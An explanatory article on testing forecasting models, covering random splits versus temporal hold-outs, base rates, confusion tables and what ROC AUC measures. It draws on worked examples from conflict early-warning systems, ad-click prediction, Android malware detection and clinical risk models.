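# Testing forecasting models on later years: temporal hold-out and the meaning of ROC AUC

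## Forecasting a yes-or-no event with a fitted model

A forecasting model for a yes-or-no event uses the information available about a case on a given date to estimate how likely the event is to follow. Banks use such models for loan defaults, hospitals for sepsis, and governments and aid organisations for outbreaks of war. A computer fits the model to past cases whose outcomes are known, and analysts then test it on other past cases before anyone relies on it. These test cases often come from later years, which is called a temporal hold-out. Analysts often report the result as a single number, the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks cases in which the event happened above cases in which it did not.

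### Rows, features and labels

The data for such a model form a table in which each row describes one unit at one date, such as a borrower on the day of the application, a patient at midnight, or a country in a particular month. The website conflictforecast.org, which publishes monthly risk estimates for more than 170 countries, uses country-months as its rows. Each row records the country's history of violence and the share of news coverage that falls under each of 15 topics (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024, *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*). These recorded quantities are the row's features.

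Every row has a forecast origin, which is the date of the forecast and the cutoff for the information used in it. It also has a horizon, the length of time after the origin within which the event must happen to count. Mueller and colleagues use horizons of 3 and 12 months. For a forecast covering January to March 2015, the features stop at December 2014. The row's outcome label is "yes" if at least one person dies in battle in the country during those three months, and "no" otherwise. One death in February produces the same label as a thousand deaths spread over all three months. Rows labeled "yes" are called positives, and rows labeled "no" are called negatives.

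Each row has a single date, but its features can draw on data from long before it. To measure how much news a country has generated, Mueller and colleagues add up the words of all earlier months, multiplying each month's count by 0.8 for every month that has passed, so last month's news counts at 80% and the news of the month before at 64%. Stanford's *Validation beyond the random split*, a course chapter on testing models, builds simpler features of the same kind for retail sales: last month's figure, the average of the last quarter, and the figure for the same month a year ago. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the organisers of VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system that also runs forecasting competitions, gave entrants 123 features per country-month, covering conflict history, politics, economics, population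 and environment.

The forecast origin, the last date the data cover, is easy to confuse with the date of publication. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) ranks 168 countries by their risk of a new mass killing beginning within two years. It came out in December 2024, but its data stop at the end of 2023 because most of its sources appear some months after the year they describe. The estimate for Syria therefore does not reflect the fall of Bashar al-Assad, which happened days before publication.

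The model gives each row a score, and a higher score means the event is more likely. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that India's score in the project's December 2025 edition was 7.5%, the fourth highest in the world. Neither two peaceful years nor a massacre would show whether that figure was right. Only a large collection of scores and outcomes can show whether a model is any good, so the assessment depends heavily on how analysts assemble that collection.

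### The base rate is partly a choice

The base rate is the share of rows that are positive. It depends partly on the world, but also to a large degree on how people define the label. Mueller and colleagues forecast both "any violence", for which one battle death is enough, and "armed conflict", for which they require 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants. A University of Cambridge article about the same team's models defines an armed-conflict outbreak differently, as a rise from below 50 deaths in a month to above 50. Water, Peace and Security, a partnership with its own early-warning tool, counts a region as positive if organised violence kills at least 10 people there over 12 months. The Early Warning Project sets its threshold at 1,000 civilians killed within a year because they belonged to a particular group, and by that definition about 1.4% of countries a year have a new case.

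The choice of rows for the table matters just as much. A country at war this month will probably be at war next month, so a model can make many correct predictions by assuming nothing will change. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, therefore drop the months of ongoing conflict and predict only whether a new one breaks out. Even then, the base rate varies enormously with the time since the last conflict. The chance of a new outbreak is close to 40% in the first month after a conflict ends, about 0.5% a month after two years of peace, and about 0.2% a month after ten. Almost nine in ten outbreaks come within two years of the last one. Forecasting for countries that have just come out of war is therefore a very different problem from forecasting for long-peaceful ones, although a table of either could be titled "conflict onset by country-month".

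### Fitting, tuning and testing

Fitting means adjusting a model so that its scores match the labels in a set of rows as closely as possible. Mueller and colleagues use a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple splits, such as whether there was violence in the past year or whether the share of military news is above some level. The computer selects the splits that best separate positives from negatives.

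A decision tree with enough splits can classify its training rows almost perfectly, because it can create a branch for every oddity in them. Most of those oddities will never recur, so a model's performance on its training rows is a poor guide to its performance on new data. Analysts therefore keep some rows out of training and test the model on those.

Analysts usually hold out two sets of rows. They use the first, the tuning rows (many textbooks say "validation set"), to choose how deep the trees may grow and how many to build. They try several settings and compare the resulting models' errors on these rows, which played no part in the fitting. The lowest measured error tends to be too low, because a model can win the comparison partly by luck. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech illustrate this with two equally good models. Suppose each model's measured error is as likely to be too low as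 too high, independently of the other's. The lower of the two will then be too low three times in four, since it is too high only when both are. With fifty candidates, the lowest is almost certain to be too low. Analysts therefore need the second held-out set, the test rows, to estimate the chosen model's error fairly. Lecture notes from UMass advise keeping the test rows in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

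Checking a model against held-out data before the final test does less harm than the rule against it suggests, at least in some settings. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than one hundred Kaggle competitions in which entrants repeatedly checked their progress against the same held-out rows before a final ranking on fresh ones. The two rankings gave little evidence of serious overfitting. Conflict researchers have more reason to worry, because most data on wars have few cases, many variables and short time series. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) warn of "second-order over-fitting", the gradual shaping of a model to one particular test set, which in their experience is most likely under these conditions.

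Real projects don't always keep the three sets separate. Mueller and colleagues first fit their model on 1989–2009, choose its settings on 2010–2014, and report results from 2010 onward, so the tuning years are also the first years of the test. They choose the settings that give the highest AUC, which is also the measure they report. The overlap probably didn't inflate the AUC much. If it had, the AUC should have dropped after 2014, but their year-by-year figures for armed conflict show no such drop.

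### An invented example, and why accuracy fails

Suppose an early-warning model covers 200 countries. At the end of each month, it scores each country's risk of a conflict beginning the next month. Its makers test it over 50 months, or 10,000 country-months, and a conflict begins in 100 of those, so the base rate is 1%. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out complications such as countries already at war, but a 1% base rate is plausible. Mueller and Rauh put the risk for previously peaceful countries below that.

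Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be misleading when the event is rare. A forecaster who answers "no" 10,000 times without looking at the data misses all 100 conflicts but is right about everything else, so her accuracy is 99%. Always answering "no" gives an accuracy of one minus the base rate, which is higher the rarer the event. Google's online course on machine learning uses the same 1% and 99% to warn students against using accuracy on imbalanced data.

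*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent the spring of 1884 forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, generally twice a day. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2% without studying the weather. Gilbert's deeper objection was that Finley had treated forecasts of a tornado and forecasts of no tornado as equally difficult. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, and the other 2,752 were easy to forecast correctly.

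The same imbalance can also harm a model during fitting. If the fitting procedure favors low overall error, forecasting a rare outbreak will probably increase the error, and a correct forecast will reduce it only slightly. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives this as a reason why a general model of conflict deaths is unlikely to predict new conflicts, even though those are the warnings decision-makers want.

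### The two-by-two table

To turn scores into yes-or-no answers, the users of a model pick a threshold and flag every row that scores above it. Suppose the threshold in the invented example flags 80 of the 100 positives and 990 of the 9,900 negatives. The result is 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 990 false positives and 8,910 true negatives.

| | Conflict began | No conflict began | Total |
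|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model's accuracy is 8,990 out of 10,000, or 89.9%. That is much lower than the accuracy of the forecaster who always answers "no", even though the model predicted four out of five conflicts and she predicted none.

Three other rates are more informative. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that are flagged (80 of 100, or 0.80). The false positive rate is the share of negatives that are flagged (990 of 9,900, or 0.10). Precision is the share of flagged rows that turn out positive (80 of 1,070, or about 7.5%).

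The true and false positive rates are calculated from the columns of the table. They are the share of cases with a conflict onset that the model flagged and the share of cases without one that it flagged. Precision is calculated from the top row and is the share of flagged cases in which a conflict began. It is the figure that matters to someone who has just received a warning and does not yet know the outcome. In an average month this model flags about 21 countries, and a conflict begins in one or two of them.

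People often mistake the false positive rate for the share of warnings that are false because of its name. In the example, the false positive rate is 10%, but more than nine in ten warnings are false. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, gives his share of false alarms as 72%. His false positive rate was 2.6%, because it divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 cases without a tornado.

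Published precision figures also depend on what the label counts as a conflict. WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024), the data page for the Water, Peace and Security tool, cautions that half of the tool's conflict predictions are false positives. That precision of 50% is far higher than 7.5%, but the tool counts ongoing conflicts as well as new ones, and ongoing conflicts are more common and easier to forecast.

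The table and all three rates depend on the chosen threshold. Ward and colleagues, for example, took a well-known statistical model of civil war, designed to explain wars rather than forecast them, and carried its probabilities forward from 1999 over the next ten years, during which 33 civil wars began.

| Threshold | Onsets flagged, of 33 | False alarms | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
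| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 6% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 26 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 256 | 45% | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 21 | 508 | 64% | 4% |

The same scores from this model give perfect precision at one threshold and 508 false alarms at another. Finance has the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), a model with a ten-day horizon catches 11.5% of episodes when the target is 0.5 false alarms per security per year, and 42.5% when the target is two.

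The invented table depends on two unexplained choices, the 10,000 rows and the threshold. Should analysts test a model on a random sample from the years they fitted it on, or on later years? And what does the AUC mean, given that it covers every threshold in a single number?

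## What a random split and a temporal hold-out each estimate

Suppose a team has country-month data from 2005 to 2024 and wants to know how well its conflict model forecasts. It could use a random split, which means shuffling the rows, fitting the model on four-fifths of them and testing it on the rest. Or it could use a temporal hold-out, such as fitting the model on 2005–2020 and testing it on 2021–2024. Both methods keep the test rows out of the fitting and produce an AUC. But the two AUCs estimate different things, so they can differ even when both are calculated correctly.

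### The two quantities

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use a notation that makes the difference easy to write down. In a slightly simplified form, P(t) is the distribution of cases in year t: how often each combination of features and label would turn up if one could go on drawing cases from that year forever. The loss ℓ(f, z) is the penalty that model f incurs on case z, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E means the average over all the cases one might draw. For a model f fitted on data from years 1 to T, the two tests estimate:

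- Random split: E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from the mixture of P(1), P(2), …, P(T)
- Temporal hold-out: E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from P(T+1)

A random split estimates how well the model performs on other cases from the same years as the training data. A temporal hold-out estimates how well it performs in one particular later period. For the AUC, z is a pair of cases from the same distribution, one positive and one negative, and the average is the share of pairs in which the model scores the positive case higher.

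Cross-validation divides the rows into several groups, or folds, and tests on each in turn a model fitted on the others. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the one model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted in the same way to other training sets of the same size. A team about to use its model wants to know that model's error, but they prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation comes closer to estimating the average. The same is true of a single random split.

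All of this assumes that cases are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Schnaubelt (2019) points out in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* that time-ordered data usually break this assumption, and therefore redefines the error to be estimated as the expected error on future data.

### The argument for testing on later years

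A forecasting model will score cases that arise after its makers have fitted it, so they want to know how well it performs on those cases. A test measures performance only on cases like the ones it contains, and randomly held-out cases resemble the training cases in ways that future cases won't. If this is right, a random split doesn't measure the performance that the makers want to know, and its estimate is usually too high.

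In a random split, the test rows resemble the training rows in several ways. If a civil war lasts 30 months, about 24 of its rows land in the training set and about six in the test set, so the model is tested on a war it was trained on. Rows for consecutive months are also nearly identical, because features such as the running count of news words change little from one month to the next. The training rows also show how violent each year was overall, which can't be known for a future year.

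The same thing happens outside conflict research. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) predicts how long computing jobs will run, and a random split puts the same users, groups and applications in both the training and test sets. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses readings taken every second aboard a Canadian coast guard ship. A random split leaves nearly every test reading with close neighbours in training, so a model can do well by interpolating between them. Training and test scores were close under the random split, which would normally reassure an analyst. When the researchers trained on the earliest 80% of the records and tested on the rest, the models built from decision trees fell far below their training scores and swapped places in the ranking with the other family of models.

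### A model that copies its neighbours

A hypothetical case isolates the effect. Suppose that every January a coin toss decides, separately for each country, whether the whole year will be violent or peaceful. Accuracy is a fair measure here because half of all country-months are violent. Nobody can predict the tosses, so a forecast for later years will be 50% accurate on average.

The model uses no political predictors. It gives each month the label of the closest month among the same country's training rows, taking the earlier one if two are equally close.

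The team has ten years of data and holds out a fifth of the months at random. Most held-out months have the previous month in training, and most of the others have the next one, so the model can copy the label of a neighbouring month. In about 91% of cases, the copied month is in the same calendar year, so its label is certain to be right. In the other 9%, mostly Januaries, the copied label is right half the time. The model's accuracy is therefore about 96%.

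Then the team fits the model on the first eight years and tests it on the last two. The closest training month to every test month is December of year eight, and that year's coin toss is independent of later ones, so the accuracy is 50%. Only this test shows that the model never had any skill at forecasting later years.

Nobody would build such a model on purpose, but a flexible model with slow-moving features can behave much like it, because the features reveal roughly which month a row comes from. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, demonstrates this on pure noise. He generated 3,000 random numbers, standing in for stock returns, and had a model predict the sum of the next 20 from four running averages of past numbers. The model copied the outcome of the training row with the most similar features. That row often came from almost the same date, and sums that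 start one step apart share 19 of their 20 terms. No model can predict random numbers, so the correlation between predictions and outcomes should have been zero. With five-fold cross-validation on shuffled rows it was 0.32. When all the training rows came before the test rows it was 0.02, which is within the range of chance.

Li also made each of the five folds an unbroken stretch of time. That scheme trains on as much later data as the shuffled one, yet the correlation was only 0.004. In another run, he removed the ten rows on either side of each test row from training, and the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.01. So the false skill came almost entirely from training on rows close to the test rows, rather than from training on later data as such. This somewhat weakens the case for a strict temporal hold-out, because testing on separated blocks of time would be enough if near-duplicates were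 the only problem.

### Drift is not leakage

Another problem is drift, which is change over time in the cases, in the base rate, or in the link between features and outcome. A bank that fitted its default model five years ago might see all three. The cases change if a new phone app brings in younger applicants. The base rate changes if a recession raises defaults among borrowers of every kind. The link changes if a steady job in a shop, once a good sign, becomes a bad one as shops close. These changes often happen together. New kinds of borrowers, for example, usually change the base rate too. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which more patients survive as surgical techniques improve, so the risks that a model learned from earlier patients no longer fit.

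Leakage occurs when analysts build or test a model with information it would not have when making a real forecast. It is a common error in testing. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. Drift, by contrast, is a real difficulty of forecasting. If wars in 2023 began for different reasons than wars in 2013, a model fitted on the earlier ones will do worse in 2023, and a sound test ought to show that. Redesigning the test can remove leakage but not drift, although refitting the model more often may reduce the harm from drift.

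Dependence between neighbouring rows and changes in conditions over time can both raise the random-split score above the later-years score, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure either effect alone. Li separates the two effects precisely. Even if every row were independent, a model trained partly on data from the test period would have information about conditions that isn't yet available to a model in real use.

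Some studies report both quantities. *Drift Happens* (2026) divides each period's data 70/30 into training and test cases. It scores a model on the test cases from the periods the model was trained on and on all the cases from later periods, and measures decay from the first score. In *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features*, Hsu, Jhu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a model on visits to a Taiwanese hospital from 2016 to 2019. They then tested it on visits from 2020 to 2022 and report that it still performed well.

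Later rows can also look different because of how the dataset was assembled. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses only clinical trials that have ended. When the researchers considered splitting them by start date, the newest trials were mostly short and small, because long trials that began at the same time were still running. A test on that split would have measured performance mostly on short trials, not on recent trials in general. Splitting by end date reduced the difference between earlier and later trials.

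### When a random split is good enough

Not every model is used to forecast later years. Some are used to fill gaps in a historical record, such as months with no reports from a country. The relevant question is then how well the model does on other cases from the same years, and a random split comes much closer to estimating this. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, states the general rule that the split must match the prediction task.

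A more technical objection is to the claim that neighbouring rows give the model an unfair advantage. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that ordinary cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict the next value of a series from its own recent values, provided that the models' errors are uncorrelated. The intuition is that the recent values already contain all the useful information from the past, so neighbouring rows can't help predict the error that remains at each step. In their simulations and a real-world example, cross-validation compared favourably with testing on later data. In his own summary, reposted on R-bloggers as *cross validation for time series* (2016), Hyndman says more broadly that the method works for any model whose predictors are lagged values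 of the response. He leaves out the condition that the errors be uncorrelated, on which the result largely depends.

Even when the condition holds, the result is probably slightly too optimistic. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that some bias generally remains. In an autoregressive series, the unpredictable part of today's value becomes part of tomorrow's features. If the analyst holds out today's row but keeps tomorrow's in training, the training data still contains some information about what was held out. The bias shrinks as the series gets longer, but in a short series it can differ between models and so change which one scores best.

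Conflict models like those described earlier don't qualify for the exemption because they use news topics as well as past violence. Also, with a 12-month horizon, the outcome windows of two consecutive rows share 11 months, so a model tends to make the same error on both.

The exemption also assumes that the process generating the data stays the same. Schnaubelt tested what happens when it changes by simulating series from eleven kinds of process, nine of which changed over time in their mean, their variance or the strength of the link between past and future values. In each run he fitted a model on the first 80% of a series and measured its real error on the last 20%. He then compared that error with the estimates that various testing schemes produced from the first 80% alone. Cross-validation gave the closest estimates when the process didn't change, but often the worst when it did, even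 by fairly small amounts. Schemes that always test on later data did better in those cases, especially when the link between past and future values shifted permanently instead of moving in cycles. On daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, shuffled cross-validation again gave the worst estimates.

A random split and a temporal hold-out can give similar results if little changes over time and the split keeps related rows together. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies forecasts of the next value of routine clinical assessments, where a rule that repeats the last value is right about 96% of the time. Between 3.8% and 4.0% of values changed in each of the training, tuning and test periods. The comparison between a fitted model and the copying rule came out much the same whether the researchers divided patients at random or by date. Copying is legitimate here, unlike in the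 coin-toss example, because the last assessment is available at the time of the forecast.

### Should the newest data be held back?

Collins and colleagues, who are clinical methodologists, accept that models deteriorate over time but advise against splitting by time when a model is first developed. They argue that a model fitted on the older patients may not reflect current patients or care. If the model is instead fitted on the newer patients, the test measures how it would have performed in the past, which they consider of little use.

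They are equally critical of random splits, because any split leaves fewer cases for fitting and fewer for testing. To show the effect, they took data on 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days, and drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients. A model developed on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. In small samples split 70/30, the AUC on the test part varied widely and was too low on average. Bootstrapping came closest to 0.815. It fits the model on all the data, refits it on many random resamples to estimate how much the original AUC overstates the model's performance, and subtracts that amount. The group recommends developing the model this way and then testing it repeatedly on new patients as they arrive.

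This is good advice for getting the best model out of a small dataset. But the bootstrap estimates performance in the population that supplied the data, which is essentially what a random split estimates. It can't show how the model will do next year. Collins and colleagues leave that to later studies, so they disagree with advocates of the temporal hold-out mainly about when to run the later test. Hospitals see new patients every day and may not have to wait long, but the wait is much harder to accept for rare political events. At the rate of about 1.4% of countries a year quoted earlier for new mass killings, 168 countries produce two or three cases a year, and collecting twenty would take more than eight years. Forecasters of such events therefore have good reason to hold out the later years of their existing data for testing.

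The blog post *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought* argues for doing so in problems such as predicting which borrowers will default. It argues that a team that ignores dates has no idea how its model will do on later data, and will probably find out after deployment that the model is worse than promised. The post also partly answers Collins and colleagues by recommending that the team refit the model on all the labelled data after the test. The refit keeps the settings chosen during tuning, such as the depth of the trees, but learns the splits inside the trees again. The team in the opening example would fit on 2005–2020, report its results for 2021–2024, and then refit on 2005–2024 before forecasting 2025.

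Refitting lets the final model learn from the newest data, but the published score then belongs to the earlier model, which nobody uses, and the refitted model is itself untested. The refitted model will usually be somewhat better, since it has learned from more cases and more recent ones, so the published score will tend to be slightly pessimistic. Li warns that this pessimism biases comparisons between models. Complex models tend to gain more from additional data than simple ones, so a test with a short training period favours the simple ones. Refitting also doesn't address the objection about small test sets. A temporal hold-out followed by a refit seems the better choice when the data are plentiful or the wait for new outcomes is long, and the advice of Collins and colleagues is stronger when the dataset is small and new cases arrive quickly.

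### One later period is still only one

A temporal hold-out also measures performance only on cases like those it contains. A test on 2021–2024 estimates performance in those years, but the model will be used in 2025 and after. P(2025) may differ from the distributions in the test years, just as those differed from the distributions in earlier years.

The difference between the two kinds of test can also vary with the forecast origin. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares a random split with a test on the following day for predicting clicks on advertisements, at two forecast origins. The random split gave a clearly higher AUC at one origin and practically the same AUC at the other. A researcher who tested only one of these dates could have drawn the wrong conclusion about random splits.

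Li quantifies how far an untested period can throw off an estimate of a model's error rate. Suppose the tests cover a share β of the whole record, and two possible worlds look the same in the tested part but have error rates that differ by Δ in the rest. The test results cannot distinguish the two worlds, so in at least one of them, any estimate of the average error over the whole record will be off by at least (1 − β)Δ/2 on average. If the tests cover the last 20% of the record and the error rates elsewhere could differ by ten percentage points, this minimum is four percentage points, however many cases the test contains.

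A longer test period helps only up to a point. Han and colleagues study how many recent periods to pool when estimating a model's current error. Pooling k periods averages out more chance variation but includes data from older conditions. With one case per period, and an expected loss that drifts by at most Δ from each period to the next, their bound on the estimate's error is roughly (k − 1)Δ + √(1/k). The first term grows with k and the second shrinks, so the best k is proportional to Δ to the power −2/3. If drift is eight times slower, the best k is four times as large. Nobody knows Δ in advance, so Han and colleagues developed a method that chooses k from the data.

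Analysts can also repeat the hold-out from successive forecast origins to see how much the score varies between periods. These repeated tests still cover only the kinds of change that occurred within the record. For example, testing a lending model on every year of a long boom does not show how well it would perform in a recession.

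## How far the two kinds of test differ in practice

A random split usually overstates how well a forecasting model performs. Several research teams have run both kinds of test on the same data, and the gaps they found range from nothing to more than half of the score. In most of these comparisons, the two tests differed in something besides the dates.

### Clicks on advertisements

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, a study from October 2026, draws on a log of 40.4 million mobile advertisements from ten days in October 2014. Users clicked on about 17% of them. The author trained three models to predict the clicks: a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up, and two neural networks called DeepFM and DCN-v2. In the random split, the training and test rows both came from all ten days. In the temporal hold-outs, the training rows came from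 five consecutive days, ending on a Saturday at one forecast origin and on the Sunday at the other, and the test rows came from the following day. The AUCs were:

| Model | Random split | Sunday, after training to Saturday | Monday, after training to Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 |
| DeepFM | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 |
| DCN-v2 | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 |

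For all three models, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the Sunday test. That amounts to about 14 more correct rankings in every 1,000 pairs of a clicked and an unclicked advertisement. The Monday test differed from the random split by at most 0.0009, and two of the three models did slightly better on the Monday.

Some of the 0.014 gap may reflect the random split's larger training set. The author capped every training set at 4 million rows, and the random split used all 4.00 million. Thinning the temporal data left 3.34 million rows for the models whose training data ended on Saturday and 3.95 million for those whose data ended on Sunday. The gap disappeared for the Sunday models, whose training sets were almost as large as the random split's. But training size can't be the whole explanation. When the Sunday models predicted the Wednesday and Thursday of that week, their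 AUC was 0.009 to 0.019 lower than under the random split, which a 1% difference in training rows can hardly explain.

The days also differed in difficulty. On Tuesday 28 October, the logistic regression reached 0.750 from one origin and 0.752 from the other, both above its random-split result. A random split averages over easy and hard days, so comparing it with a single day mixes the effect of the split with the effect of the day. The author acknowledges this and notes that comparing results on the same target day would isolate the effect of the split.

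The random split also overstated how well the logistic regression was calibrated, that is, how closely its predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. The average difference between predicted and observed click rates was 0.0051 under the random split, 0.0092 on the Sunday and 0.0097 on the Monday. The random split therefore understated this error by almost half even on the Monday, when the AUCs were practically identical. For the two neural networks, the comparison varied too much between training runs to support a conclusion.

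### Making the comparison fairer

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) removed one of these complications by keeping the training sets the same size. They assembled eight industrial datasets with dates, on matters such as loan defaults, insurance sales and grocery delivery times. They split each dataset three times at random and three times by date, with the same numbers of training, tuning and test rows in both kinds of split, and ran four kinds of model 15 times on each split. The models generally did worse on later data. Their scores tended to vary more between runs, which makes it harder to tell which model is best.

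The ranking of the models changed as well. XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, lost some of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets when the test rows came from later dates. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree-based models may do better under random splits because they exploit leakage over time. The earlier study of ship fuel consumption fits this explanation, since its tree-based models also lost ground on later records.

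For a team choosing between models, a change in ranking is worse than an equal increase in every score. If a random split added 0.02 to every model's AUC, the team would overestimate how well its chosen model performs but would still pick the right one. If the split added 0.03 to one model and nothing to another, the team could pick the wrong model.

Even when the training sets are equal, the two tests use different cases. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, solved this problem by keeping the test set fixed and changing only the training data. They used 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, about 6.5% of which moderators had rejected. After reducing the number of accepted comments to balance the two classes, they trained models to reproduce the moderators' decisions. The test comments came from the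 last eight months. One model was trained only on earlier comments, and the other on an equally large random sample from the whole period, excluding the test comments.

The model trained on the mixed sample had an F1 of 0.632, compared with 0.590 for the model trained only on earlier comments. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1. Both models were tested on the same comments, so the difference of 0.042 can't be due to the test cases. Only about a third of the mixed sample came from the test months, and the difference might have been larger if that share had been higher.

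The difference varied widely around that average over the eight months. It was only 0.010 in January 2020 but 0.117 in March, as the pandemic brought in vocabulary that the earlier comments did not contain. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the test comments of March and April. Both models' scores fell between November and June, from 0.693 to 0.572 with the mixed sample and from 0.655 to 0.473 with earlier comments only. If the record had ended in January, the choice of split would have looked much less important.

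### Android malware

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger gap in computer security. It investigated whether detecting malicious Android apps was as close to solved as published F1 scores of up to 0.99 suggested. This task is detection rather than forecasting, because an app is already malicious or harmless when the detector examines it. But a detector in use must classify apps that appeared after its training, so the same question arises about how to split the data.

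Their data covered 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, first with ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes the years, and then by training on 2014 and testing on 2015 and 2016. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58, and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Cross-validation is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training set, and a detector that has learned from one variant can often recognise the others. In real use, however, new families keep appearing. A similar problem arises when a random split puts months of the same civil war in both the training and test sets. Some of the fall is probably due to a smaller training set, since the test by date trained on a single year of apps, while cross-validation trains on nine-tenths of three years.

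Results also depend on whether the test data come before or after the training data. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested the detectors on apps older than the training apps, the F1 was 0.76 for Drebin and 0.49 for MaMaDroid, well above the results on newer apps. Justen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided their comments into five four-month blocks, trained a model on each and tested it on the others. Models lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest that this is because news coverage keeps much of its old vocabulary while adding new words. A model that does well on years before its training data may therefore still do badly on the years after.

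*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended the malware study to 259,230 apps, with data up to 2018. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 under cross-validation to 0.47 on later apps, and the F1 of a neural network with the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Kan and colleagues found less drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android results are a poor guide even to other kinds of malware, let alone to civil wars or loan defaults.

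### Two clinical models

Medical researchers often report both tests when they validate a model, usually with far fewer cases. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults*, studied 690 patients aged 60 or over with at least two chronic diseases at one Chinese hospital. They predicted whether a patient would die, have an unplanned hospital admission, make repeated emergency visits or newly lose daily functioning within a year. About 21% of the patients had at least one of these outcomes. The AUC was 0.826 when they trained the model on 483 patients chosen at random and tested it on the other 207. It was 0.819 when they trained on the 518 patients who enrolled before July 2024 and tested on the 172 who enrolled in the following six months.

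The model is a logistic regression with seven yes-or-no features, such as a hospital stay in the past year. Zhou and colleagues chose these from 28 candidates using the random training set, which contained patients from the whole study period. They don't report repeating this selection for the test by date. If they kept the same seven features, some of the later patients had already influenced the choice of features, and the 0.819 may be slightly too high.

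The AUC fell further in Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, a study of 966 cancer patients in Beijing. The model uses seven features, including age, anxiety and social support, to identify patients who feel highly uncertain about their illness. Its AUC was 0.724 on 202 randomly held-out patients and 0.663 on 290 later ones. Both results come from the same fitted model, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference. The model's probabilities were also less accurate for the later patients. Lu and colleagues suggest that the patients, their treatment or their nursing care had changed, although the study lasted only six months. As with the malware detectors, the task isn't really forecasting, because the patients answered the questions about anxiety and uncertainty at the same time. Lu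 and colleagues describe the model as a classifier of patients' current state.

The samples are too small to show that one model's performance fell over time and the other's did not. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the 95% intervals are 0.645 to 0.803 for the random patients and 0.587 to 0.739 for the later ones. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a fall of 0.061, plus or minus 0.11. The same calculation for Zhou and colleagues gives a fall of 0.007, plus or minus 0.07. Both results are compatible with no fall and with a fall of 0.06.

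### What makes a large gap more likely

Closely related rows, such as malware samples from the same family, are the clearest warning sign. Rubachev and colleagues found some kind of data leakage in 11 of the 100 datasets they reviewed from existing benchmarks. In one, the task is to predict demand for shared bicycles from the weather and the time, and a random split lets a model learn from hours close to the one it must predict. A model has much less opportunity to do this with the seven features in the study by Zhou and colleagues, because each patient appears once and many patients share the same combination of answers.

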